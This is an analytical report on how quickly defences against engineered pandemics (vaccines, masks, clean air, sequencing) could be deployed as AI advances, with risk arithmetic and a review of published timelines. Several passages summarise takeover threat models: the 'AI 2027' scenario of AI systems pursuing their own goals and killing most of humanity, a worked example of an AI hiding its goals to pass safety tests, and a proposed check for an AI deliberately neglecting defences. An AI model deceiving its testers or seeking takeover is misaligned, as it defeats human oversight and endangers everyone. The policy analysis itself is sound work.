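|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design | 13 January | 2 |
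| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 65 |
| Final trial begins, with 30,000 people | 27 July | 198 |
| First results on effectiveness | 16 November | 310 |
| US emergency authorisation | 18 December | 342 |
| Half of Americans fully vaccinated, with any vaccine | Early August 2021 | About 570 |

The most common mistake in estimating vaccine timing is to quote the second row as though it were the last. Design took less than 1% of the time to authorisation, and was quick because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. Finding a weak point in a less familiar virus might take longer. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s and still have no vaccine against it.

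Adding up the stages can also overestimate the total time, because some stages overlap. Companies began making doses before the trials ended, with governments carrying much of the financial risk. Without that overlap, the first injections would have come later.

Delivery still slowed vaccination. The US government had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020. About 12 million doses had reached the states by then, but only about 3 million people had received one. By late spring 2021 supply exceeded demand, and the problem became a lack of trust. Poorer countries waited much longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

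Tests and drugs for COVID-19 became available at very different speeds. Laboratories had a working PCR test within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published, but the kits that the CDC sent to American states in February 2020 had a faulty component, and most states could not do their own testing for several weeks. The antiviral drug Paxlovid reached patients only in December 2021, almost two years after the sequence was published. The quickest success was dexamethasone, an old, cheap steroid. A large British trial that began in March 2020 showed by June that it cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals could use it at once because factories already made it and doctors knew its side effects, though it did nothing to stop the virus spreading.

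### What AI can and cannot shorten

AI has helped most with the analysis involved in detecting outbreaks and designing countermeasures. The gain in detection has been measured. SecureBio has cut human review by about 80% by having leading AI models handle the clear-cut cases among flagged fragments. Software that predicts protein shapes also speeds up the search for vaccine and antibody designs. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) adds the search for new uses of old drugs, and names two projects: a pandemic preparedness engine at the vaccine coalition CEPI, and MIT's VaxSeer, which helps choose strains for influenza vaccines. The report describes AI's effect on countermeasures in general as potential.

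Against a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, perfect vaccine-design software would save two days. It would save much more time against an unfamiliar virus, where finding any design that works might take months or years. An AI system that identified an effective existing drug in the first week, as dexamethasone proved to be for COVID-19, would also save a great deal of time, because the drug would already be in production.

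After designing a vaccine, scientists have to make a clean batch and check it in cells and animals before giving it to the first volunteer. These steps took 63 days for Moderna's vaccine. Automated laboratories could shorten some of this, but an animal's immune system still needs weeks to respond.

Trials are the hardest stage to speed up. Moderna's volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the researchers began counting cases two weeks after the second, so the trial couldn't start to measure protection until six weeks after the first dose. The researchers then had to wait for people to fall ill. Suppose 15,000 people receive a placebo, one in 1,000 of them falls ill each week, and the researchers need 150 cases. If the vaccine works well, nearly all the cases come from the placebo group, at about 15 a week, so the wait is about ten weeks. Doubling the number of volunteers would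 halve the wait, while good masks and clean air would lengthen it because fewer volunteers would catch the disease. AI can help find hospitals for a trial and write the paperwork, but it can't speed up volunteers' immune responses.

Safety checks also take time. For emergency authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA wanted half the trial participants to have been followed for at least two months after their last dose. With the four weeks between doses, that is about 90 days from the first injection.

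Faster approval would save little time. Moderna applied for authorisation of its COVID-19 vaccine on 30 November 2020 and received it 18 days later. Grimm notes that the FDA has been adopting AI to speed up its work, but even an instant review would have brought the vaccine forward by less than three weeks.

Manufacture and delivery depend on factories, refrigerated transport, nurses and people willing to be vaccinated. Better planning software might have helped to move some of the 9 million doses that were unused in December 2020. But it would not have built a factory in Africa, and it seems unlikely to persuade people who distrust both the government and the technology.

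### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international goal of having safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of a new threat. Two Health Policy Watch articles start the count at different points. *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* starts it when someone identifies the threat, while *World is Unprepared for Next Global Pandemic*, on the previous year's assessment, starts it when an international emergency is declared. The World Health Organization declared one for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, 19 days after the virus's sequence was published. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about 80-fold in 19 days, so two forecasts of "100 days" with different starting points could describe epidemics of very different sizes.

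Moderna's dates show how demanding the 100-day goal is. The company began its final trial 133 days after injecting the first volunteer. If it had begun that trial on the day of the first injection, and every other stage had taken the same time, authorisation would still have come on day 209. Reaching 100 days means authorising a vaccine without waiting for a full trial of whether it prevents disease. Regulators would have to rely on what they already knew about similar vaccines and on signs of an immune response in the first volunteers. This is plausible for a virus from a well-studied family, but much less so for one from a neglected family.

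The Secretariat, which tracks progress, concluded in its latest assessment, published on 27 January 2026, that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Vaccines are the best funded of the three, and in 2025 CEPI and its partners made progress on vaccines for mpox, Marburg, Nipah and pandemic influenza. Treatments are furthest behind. Few candidates have reached the middle stages of trials, and several have been dropped. Test developers struggle mainly to get samples of the pathogens.

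Funding for research on all three fell again in the 2024 financial year. In 2025 the United States closed Project NextGen, BARDA's programme for better COVID-19 vaccines, and government-funded centres that looked for antiviral drugs. The United Kingdom, Germany and France also cut their spending on international health and research. However, nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet a World Health Organization standard for maturity, and several African manufacturers are expanding. A coalition to develop treatments is due to begin work in 2026, with limited money.

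The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat calls the arrangements for launching an emergency response "under-tested". Its press release, *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), adds that outbreaks in 2025 showed persistent weaknesses in early detection. The Secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027, and nobody has yet settled who will track the target after that.

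### Whether the vaccine can arrive in time

With a three-day doubling time, an unchecked disease would go from one infection to the whole world in 33 doublings, or about 99 days. This is only a rough guide, because real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, but it means that a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late to protect a population that took no other measures. If the 100 days start when 0.01% of people have caught the disease, and the aim is to keep the total below 10% until vaccines are available, infections can double only about ten times in that period. Masks, distancing and clean air would have to lengthen the doubling time from three days to ten.

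| When the outbreak is found | Vaccine after 100 days | Vaccine after 342 days, as for Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% infected | Doubling time of at least 10 days | At least 34 days |
| 0.2% infected | At least 18 days | At least 61 days |
| 5% infected | At least 100 days | At least 342 days |

The bottom row shows what happens when the 0.2% sample takes two weeks to process. Lengthening the doubling time to 342 days is so close to stopping the disease that the measures would have to contain the outbreak on their own, and the vaccine would hardly matter to the decision. Early detection makes a vaccine on a realistic timetable useful, and it is also cheaper to improve than the timetable.

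As of late 2026, a reasonable estimate for a virus from a well-studied family is vaccine authorisation after about 200 to 340 days, not 100. The lower figure assumes Moderna's timetable with no gap before the final trial. Protecting half the people in a rich country might take several months more, and the rest of the world longer. For an unfamiliar virus, there may be no vaccine at all during the period when masks and clean air have to protect people. The range would narrow if a government rehearsed the whole sequence, from sampling sewage to vaccinating a volunteer, on a harmless or familiar virus and published how many days each step took.

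## Putting the dates together

If serious funding begins in 2027, reusable masks could reach American essential workers by 2029, a national sequencing network could be running by 2029 or 2030, and cleaner air could reach most shared rooms in the early to mid-2030s. Each of these dates covers one defence in one country. Several analysts have tried to estimate how long all or part of the transition period will last, and their answers range from two and a half years to several decades. They have different levels of defensive robustness in mind, and they disagree about how much AI will speed up the defenders' work.

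### What the published dates refer to

Shulman's estimate is the longest. In 2020 he thought humanity would probably come safely through "some years or decades of vulnerability". He guessed 2050 for sequencing capacity, without allowing for AI speeding things up, and gave no date for the sealed buildings his end state also requires.

In 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US advisory group, proposed an "Apollo Program" of federal investment to end the era of pandemic threats by 2030, a much nearer date. *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) makes AI the programme's sixteenth technology priority and calls for spending on AI-enabled surveillance, diagnostics, medical countermeasures and screening of DNA orders. The 2030 date now looks very hard to meet, since even a national sequencing network may not be running until then.

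Snyder-Beattie gave the shortest figure. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he proposed a crash programme to put all four parts of his plan in place in about two and a half years. When Wiblin asked whether AI progress had set that deadline, he said "possibly", but added that he thought the work could be done in that time and saw no reason not to be ambitious. He thought even a 10% chance that AI would help people make biological weapons faster was reason enough to sprint.

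His figure is a target rather than a forecast, and he was still looking for people to run large parts of the programme. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that cover the worst cases. If the programme had started at the time of the interview, it would end by mid-2028, but as of late 2026 nobody has committed the money for the masks. The plan only buys time for medicine, so finishing it would bring continuity but might not bring containment.

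Amodei's January 2026 essay is more specific about when the danger begins than about when it ends. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he believes that within a year or two the world will face a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for AI systems with Nobel-level ability in many fields. He would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack when the chances are "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". He lists defences worth developing, including air purification, protective equipment and rapid vaccines, but doesn't say when any of them could be ready.

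By June he was writing that "biological risks may soon follow" the cyber risks of the newest models, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Biological Risks May Soon Follow*. That month, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to invest in making biological attacks harder to carry out.

*AI and Biological Risk*, one forecaster's paper written before the end of 2025, gives late 2025 as the median date for AI that can help novices acquire and use biological weapons, and late 2026 for AI that can help experts develop new ones. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues and Anthropic's 2026 assessments suggest that both dates were too early, though neither settles the matter.

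Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, described the next 18 months as probably pivotal for voluntary safety practices, evaluation frameworks and international coordination. That period ends around the middle of 2027. It concerns the rules for AI and biology, so a government that had them in place by then would still need to buy masks.

The remaining estimates depend on AI transforming the economy. *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, describes superhuman AI arriving by 2027. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in July that if AI moved that fast, buildings could have the sensors, lamps and filters they need by 2030. Kokotajlo reposted the essay with point-by-point answers in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). A few months earlier, MacAskill and Moorhouse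 had predicted that an explosion of new technology would raise the annual risk of global catastrophe "for many years".

| Analysis | Made in | Date or duration | Level of robustness | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | 2020 | Enough sequencing in many nations by 2050; "some years or decades" of danger | Near-zero risk | Sequencing keeps getting cheaper, and greater wealth pays for sealed buildings |
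| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | 2021, updated 2026 | 2030 | Roughly containment | Sustained federal investment |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | March 2025 | Higher annual risk "for many years" | None given | AI matches human researchers, and countries do not agree to slow it down |
| Buterin | July 2025 | 2030 | Containment of airborne diseases | AI moves as fast as in *AI 2027*, and defenders have strong AI too |
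| Snyder-Beattie | 2025 | About 2.5 years from the start | Continuity, while medicine catches up | Money and staff are available from the start |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI in perhaps 1–2 years; no date for defences | None given | AI keeps improving at its recent pace |

Averaging these dates or subtracting one author's from another's would be a mistake. Buterin's 2030 date, for example, is for a scenario in which AI is already covering fields with factories by then. He was testing someone else's scenario and says he expects AI to develop more slowly. Counting from late 2025, as the start of the transition period, to his 2030, as its end, therefore doesn't show that the gap will last about four years.

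### Whether defence would speed up too

In the worse of the scenario's two endings, the fictional rivals OpenBrain, in America, and DeepCent, in China, build AI systems that pursue their own goals. The systems join forces and kill most of humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030. Buterin objected that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had let the leading AI gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stayed roughly the same. Their timeline included cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he thought people with medicine that good would also have much better protection against infection.

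He supported this with rough arithmetic. Cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold. If infected people found out immediately and stayed at home, that might cut it threefold, and a treatment that strengthened immunity in the airways might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. He gave a range of 10 to 20, which he thought was enough to stop even measles.

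These factors are guesses. The reproduction number of measles is usually put at 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would be just enough to stop it, but a tenfold cut would not. A good portable filter achieves about the fourfold cut assumed for air, though not between people talking face to face. The threefold cut requires a test that warns people within hours, and no such test is in wide use. A Wildfire disease with a reproduction number of 5.5 leaves more room for error. Even if cleaner air and early warnings each cut its spread only twofold, the total reduction would be sixfold, bringing the number down to about 0.9.

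Buterin argued that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can equip buildings with defences by then. He wanted deterrence by denial, with defences good enough that an AI already in a powerful position would see a high chance of at least partial failure and decide not to attack. He did not expect people to come through such an attack unharmed.

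His case depends on three stated conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and at least some of them must be independent of the hostile AI. The hostile AI must not be able to disable other countries' defences by hacking them. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could foil a biological attack, and that a rival company with a trustworthy superhuman AI could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. He also agreed that slower AI progress would leave more room for defensive technology. But he saw no contradiction in the scenario, because he imagined the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028. There would be impressive new medicine, but the AI systems developing it would also be planning the attack and could neglect any defence that would stop them.

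Kokotajlo also thought that any trustworthy AI that did exist would probably lose if it were six months behind. Tom Davidson, who researches AI-enabled coups, disagreed in the comments. He argued that a takeover and any large programme of physical construction would both take years, so a six-month lag seemed fine. If he is right, the number of trustworthy AI developers matters more than which one is ahead.

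Davidson also suggested a way to catch an AI that was neglecting defence on purpose. Human experts could independently list the 50 most promising defensive projects, and the company could treat any good idea the AI had left out as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted this would work. People already disagree about what a responsible company should do, he said, so if an AI funded some impressive defensive projects but skipped the decisive ones, its neglect would not be obvious. Lukas Finnveden, who has written about coups with Davidson, thought the test would have a substantial effect if everyone at the company supported it, and Kokotajlo conceded that this would be different.

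The dispute depends mainly on who controls the strongest AI systems. Kokotajlo's reply is strong if those systems are the attackers. It is much less convincing if the attacker is a cult, a lone individual or a government with weaker AI than its rivals, because then the owners of the best systems want the defences to work. For human attackers, the dispute depends on whether masks, filters and sequencing machines can spread around the world as fast as the ability to attack.

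### How faster research changes the gap

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in detail that research will speed up enormously. They estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI matches human researchers, most of the growth in research effort would come from AI. They calculate that a 1,000-fold increase in research effort might produce a century of technological progress in a decade, and they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They project an increase of at least ten billion-fold over the ten years after AI matches human researchers, so they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

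A century's worth of development in a decade would not have to include a century of progress in vaccines. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it could happen even if medicine made no progress at all. They expect the fastest advances in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower ones where experiments are expensive or slow, as in drug development. They also allow for a lag of a few years before extra research effort starts to produce new technology.

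A simple formula shows how this affects the gap. Let Rₐ be the years of research that still separate attackers from a feasible attack, at today's pace, and R_d the years of research that defenders still need. D is the time needed to manufacture and distribute the defences. If AI speeds up all research by a factor of s, and manufacture and distribution by a factor of q, the gap is

(R_d ÷ s + D ÷ q) − Rₐ ÷ s.

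As an invented example, suppose attackers are ten years of research away, and defenders need four years of research followed by three years of deployment.

| What AI speeds up | Attack feasible after | Defences ready after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 7 years | Defences arrive 3 years early |
| Research, tenfold | 1 year | 3.4 years | A gap of 2.4 years |
| Research tenfold, deployment threefold | 1 year | 1.4 years | A gap of about 5 months |

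Speeding up research for both sides turns the defenders' comfortable lead into a gap, because they had less research left to speed up and their deployment takes as long as before. As s grows very large, the gap approaches D ÷ q, the time needed to make and distribute the defences. Masks need almost no research, so the government could start deploying them today. In the tenfold case, that would shorten the gap from 2.4 years to two.

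Rₐ is zero for governments that can already make known weapons, so every speed-up shortens the gap for them. The same technology could therefore widen the gap for novices and narrow it for states. The formula leaves out the attackers' own laboratory work, which AI may not speed up much either, so it somewhat overstates the gap.

Buterin in effect says that q will rise along with s. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect q to rise too, but later. In their account, AI designs robots, people build the first ones, and only then can factories expand without a shortage of workers holding them back.

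### What slows deployment

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, building a high-tech factory takes about one to three years, and the fastest case they cite, a Tesla plant in Shanghai, took ten months. In their simple example, automated factories take two years to build and three-quarters of them are always building more factories, so the number of factories would double about every two and a half years. They think growth could eventually be much faster, with output doubling in months.

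If mask output started at 80,000 a day and doubled every two and a half years, supplying every American would take about five years, compared with more than 11 at constant output. An ordinary government could do it sooner by paying for several factories at once, so output of simple products is limited by money rather than a lack of robots. Automation would help more with making far-ultraviolet lamps and refitting buildings, which take a lot of skilled labour.

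Institutions also run on their own schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century's technological change happening while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They also cite the meeting at which advisers to the US drug regulator considered the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. It took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice. An AI system that analysed the trial data in an hour would not have shortened the notice period.

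Laws like that one can change in advance, but only if somebody wants to change them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Few government programmes go from proposal to completion in that time.

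Money is the most obvious political limit. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* welcomes three new biodefence companies, which had raised $30 million, $15 million and $4 million, but questions who will buy their products. The usual buyer is the government, and the US budget proposal for 2026 would have cut BARDA by $361 million, about seven times what the three companies had raised together. Congress rejected deep health cuts that year, but a company deciding whether to build a production line still has to plan for the chance that its main customer will stop buying.

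Shulman's hope that spending on defences would rise as the threat grew may be too optimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, noted in a comment on Buterin's essay that the world made no massive investment in fast defences even after COVID-19. The closure of Project NextGen in 2025 supports his point.

Snyder-Beattie cited an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, that there are roughly even odds of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 or worse within 25 years. If the risk is the same every year, there is about a 24% chance of one in the next ten years. Such a pandemic might finally persuade governments to buy good defences, but it would also use up whatever they had already stockpiled.

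### What a delay costs

To illustrate how much the length of the gap matters, suppose the annual risk of a catastrophic attack without defences is 1% for ten years. That is within the range of expert forecasts for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, but probably too high for one with 100 million. Suppose also that the best defence programme eventually reduces the annual risk by 90%.

A year at 90% protection carries a tenth of the risk of an undefended year, so ten such years count as one. While protection rises steadily from nothing to 90%, it averages 45%, so each of those years counts as 0.55. Adding these up gives U, the equivalent number of undefended years, and the total risk is

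1 − e^(−0.01 × U).

This calculation spreads the risk evenly through each year. Compounding it once a year would raise the total risk without defences from 9.5% to 9.6%.

| Defence programme | Equivalent undefended years (U) | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.5% |
| Steady build-up over ten years | 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 | 5.4% |
| Build-up over 2.5 years | 2.5 × 0.55 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 2.125 | 2.1% |
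| The same 2.5-year build-up, begun three years late | 3 + 2.5 × 0.55 + 4.5 × 0.1 = 4.825 | 4.7% |

Starting three years late more than doubles the risk under the crash programme, which is then only slightly better than the slow programme started on time. If the crash programme started three years and nine months late, the risk would be the same under both.

Starting the programme late does more harm than running it slowly. If it began on time but took five years instead of two and a half, the total would be 3.2%. If it began two and a half years late and then kept to schedule, it would finish on the same day, but the total would be 4.3%. The slow programme does better because it protects some people along the way, as when a government delivers masks in batches. A four-month adaptation buffer, during which no attacker has the new ability, would lower the total for the prompt crash programme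 from 2.1% to 1.8%.

The 1% figure matters less to these comparisons than it seems. At 0.1% a year, every total would be about a tenth as large, and the late programme would still carry more than twice the risk of the prompt one. The shape of the risk over time, and the strength of the protection, matter more:

| Defence programme | Constant 1% risk | Risk rises from 0 to 2% | Risk rises from 1% to 3% | Constant 1% risk, protection reaches only 50% |
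|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 9.5% | 18.1% | 9.5% |
| Build-up over ten years | 5.4% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Build-up over 2.5 years | 2.1% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| The same, three years late | 4.7% | 2.6% | 7.2% | 6.9% |

In the second column of figures the average risk is still 1%, but most of the risk comes in the later years, when defences are stronger. A delay then adds less risk, and a late crash programme is clearly better than a slow one that starts on time. This is roughly the situation if novices are the main danger and AI is only beginning to help them. In the third column the danger is already present and growing, as it may be with trained people, and the same three-year delay adds about four percentage points.

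Weak protection changes the results most. If protection never exceeds 50%, even the prompt crash programme leaves a total risk of 5.5%, slightly more than if protection took ten years to reach 90%. Wiblin introduced Snyder-Beattie's plan as one that his team believes could reduce the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes by at least half, and possibly much more. If it achieves only half, most of the benefit of its speed disappears. The weaker programme also leaves an annual risk of 0.5% after the tenth year, compared with 0.1% for the stronger one, and that difference adds up for as long as attackers remain.

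## How the long run with many powers differs

The totals for the crash programme and its alternatives cover only ten years, but attackers and advanced AI will still exist after that. If several states, companies or groups go on holding comparably advanced AI (a multipolar world), even a small annual risk adds up over centuries. Getting through the transition period depends on speed and preparation, while living safely with many powers afterwards depends on whether the annual risk falls close to zero and stays there.

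### Adding up a small risk

At Shulman's illustrative annual risk of 0.05%, the average wait for a catastrophe is 2,000 years, but there is an even chance of one within about 1,400 years and a 4% chance within an 80-year lifetime. The total risk over about 200 years at that level is 9.6%, the same as over ten years at 1% a year.

Delay does much more good against a temporary danger than against a permanent one. Suppose that in one world defences take ten years to build and the risk then falls to almost nothing, while in another the risk never changes:

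| | 1% a year for ten years, then almost nothing | 0.05% a year for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| No further action | 9.6% | 39.4% |
| Attackers held back for the first ten years | Almost nothing | 39.1% |
| Annual risk halved | 4.9% | 22.1% |

Holding attackers back for ten years removes nearly all the danger from the first world but almost none from the second, where 990 dangerous years remain.

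The total risk over the long run stays small only if the annual risk keeps falling. If the annual risk started at 0.05% and halved every century, the total would never exceed about 7%. If it fell to 0.01% and stayed there, a catastrophe would become more likely than not within 7,000 years.

The value of surviving the next decade also depends on what follows it. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) extended an earlier model of extinction risk and found that pessimism about the risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. For example, if every catastrophe ended civilisation and the risk stayed at 1% a year for ever, removing the first ten years of risk would add exactly ten years to civilisation's expected future, because the risk afterwards would be unchanged. If the risk instead vanished after those ten years and civilisation could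 last 10,000 years, removing the first ten years of risk would add more than 950 years. Most biological catastrophes would leave most people alive, so preventing one is very valuable in either case.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody can put one back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the political order changes a great deal. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

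Bostrom calls the present order the "semi-anarchic default condition". Police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and states cannot reliably solve their gravest shared problems. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Because of them, a weapon that any individual could make would be disastrous. So would one that only states could make, if it strongly rewarded whoever struck first. He thinks advances in biology could produce either kind of weapon.

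In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers a dangerous technique and closes when people can afford to stop it from causing unacceptable damage, so it never closes if no protection is possible. The transition period would be such a vulnerability. Bostrom wants inventors and funders to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as outbreak monitoring and air filters, which he calls differential technological development. This gives people more time, but he concedes that it cannot on its own solve a vulnerability that lasts, for example because attackers keep their advantage even when technology is fully mature.

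Reducing the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe may also help less than it seems to. When each attempt has a known chance of success, halving the attempts halves the expected number of successes. But nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that does not exist yet. Suppose a million people would be willing, and the number needed could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would then prevent a catastrophe only if more than 500,000 were needed. That range covers about 0.3 of the six tenfold steps, so the risk falls by about 5%. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5% to 10%.

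Bostrom concludes that protecting the world against most black balls would require both policing good enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to restrain states. As an example of such policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI software watches for suspicious activity. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse to control its citizens closely enough to prevent it.

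Bostrom does not recommend building this. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also deliberately says little about the objections to mass surveillance and world government. The paper is therefore much stronger on what a vulnerable world would require than on whether we live in one.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), by the physicist Michael Nielsen, sets out an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without new forms of government. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range and argues that the laws of physics do not determine where the world falls between them. Whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond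 to it and, by the same reasoning, on how clean their indoor air is.

### Whether many powers can live together safely

People who dislike both universal surveillance and world government often hope that many powers can coexist because none would gain by attacking. A common version of this view is that decentralised power is stable only if defence has the advantage. If attack has the advantage, each power has a reason to strike before its rivals do, and even a peaceful government will arm itself out of fear.

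That condition may be hard to meet. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), defences would have to be effective against every weapon of mass destruction, and some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. The paper leaves what a stable multipolar world would look like if defence succeeded as a question for further research.

Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) asked whether AI systems that do what their operators intend could protect people from hostile systems powerful enough to take over the world. Their study, *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, proposes combining defences in particular fields, such as biology and computer security, with checks on AI systems themselves and tools that help officials decide quickly. Each defence would be imperfect, but one might catch what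 another missed.

In their worked example, a fictional logistics AI hides its goals well enough to pass its safety tests, but security software detects unusual network traffic and people shut the system down. The example illustrates the idea but is not evidence that it works, because the writers chose the outcome.

They also identify a way for the arrangement to fail, which they call the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one field, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the defenders' success in every other field is useless. They rate biology as "strongly offense dominant", the worst rating on their list, though they describe the ratings as speculative. The theorem is true almost by definition, so the dispute is over whether winning in one field would be enough. An epidemic that killed many people but left essential services running would not by itself put anyone in control.

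Otto and SammyDMartin add that a defensive AI, unlike a hostile one, has to obey the law. A police system could act only after a crime and only within its own country, while a military one could act abroad but might start a war. Defenders do have lawful access to money, staff and the public's trust. Legal limits seriously hinder defenders chasing a hostile system across computer networks, but they matter much less for physical protection, since a school can run an air filter without entering another country or waiting for a crime. Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, and that a world with many AI systems could face an existential threat even if developers had learned to make AI do what people intend.

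The Course Correct objects that each combination of attacker, defender and goal has its own balance. This makes an overall verdict even harder to reach. For a single goal, five powers have 20 balances between them, since either member of each pair could attack, and ten powers have 90. If the total annual risk among ten powers is to stay at 0.05% and is spread evenly, each of the 90 can contribute no more than about one chance in 180,000 a year.

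Nobody has settled how to combine so many balances into one. Suppose in nine conflicts the attacker must outspend the defender by 10 to 1, and in a tenth the attacker needs to spend only a hundredth as much as the defender. The geometric mean is about 5 to 1 in the defender's favour. But a hostile AI looking for a war to provoke would choose the tenth conflict, so for that danger the worst balance matters more than the average.

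*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading technologies that favour defence and withholding catastrophic ones that favour attack. This rule is harder to apply with many powers, because a technology can favour defence between one pair and attack between another. It works best for products like air filters, which are of little use as weapons, although a side that alone has such protection can still be more tempted to attack. *The Course Correct* concludes that peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation. That is probably right for rival governments, but diplomacy can do little to stop a lone attacker.

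### Whether surviving the transition is enough

Even with masks, clean air and surveillance in place, a pathogen that persisted in the environment could get past them, and so could a threat nobody has thought of.

Nielsen gives an imaginary example of a threat that nobody would foresee. A planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is made of magnesium with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learned enough chemistry to start one, the sand could burn across the whole planet, releasing oxygen from the atmosphere. They could not have learned of this danger from their thousands of years of safety, because they had been safe only as long as they didn't know how to start a fire.

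The example does not show that biology holds such a surprise, but even rare surprises would matter. If there were a 1% chance each decade that a new threat would get past existing defences and cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century would be 9.6%, the same as in ten years at 1% a year.

Governments can also let defences lapse quickly, as Canada's expired masks and the closure of Project NextGen show. Both happened within a few years of COVID-19. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual risk is 0.01% when defences work and 1% when they have lapsed, and that they have lapsed in one year out of 20. The average risk is then about 0.06% a year, and the lapsed years account for more than four-fifths of it. Halving the risk in the years when defences work would lower the average only to about 0.055%, while halving the number of lapsed years would lower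 it to about 0.035%. The real benefit of reliability could be larger, because an attacker can wait for a lapse.

Protection would also be uneven, and AI may add a new kind of inequality. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) points out that people with poor internet access or little technical knowledge may be unable to use AI for defence, while still being exposed to what others do with it. In biology, a country without sequencing laboratories would gain little from software that analyses sequences, even if the software were free. An outbreak that began there could spread widely before anyone identified it. Relying on AI for defence therefore requires continued funding for laboratories and trained staff in places that cannot afford them.

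### Whether a world of many powers is doomed

These problems do not show that disaster is certain. The claim that a multipolar world must eventually destroy itself assumes that the annual risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. If the risk keeps falling, the total can stay small forever, as in the case where the risk halves every century. Bostrom says his hypothesis does not mean civilisation is doomed, because people could change the political conditions that make it vulnerable.

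Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for several powers holding weapons of mass destruction. Nine states have them, and none has used one in war since 1945. But 81 years without use rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 3.6%, so the record is compatible with a risk that would be intolerable over centuries. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. A 50% chance of war over 40 years is about 1.7% a year, 34 times Shulman's figure. Other prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, thought the risk was always very low. The precedent shows that several armed powers can survive for decades, but not whether they can survive for much longer.

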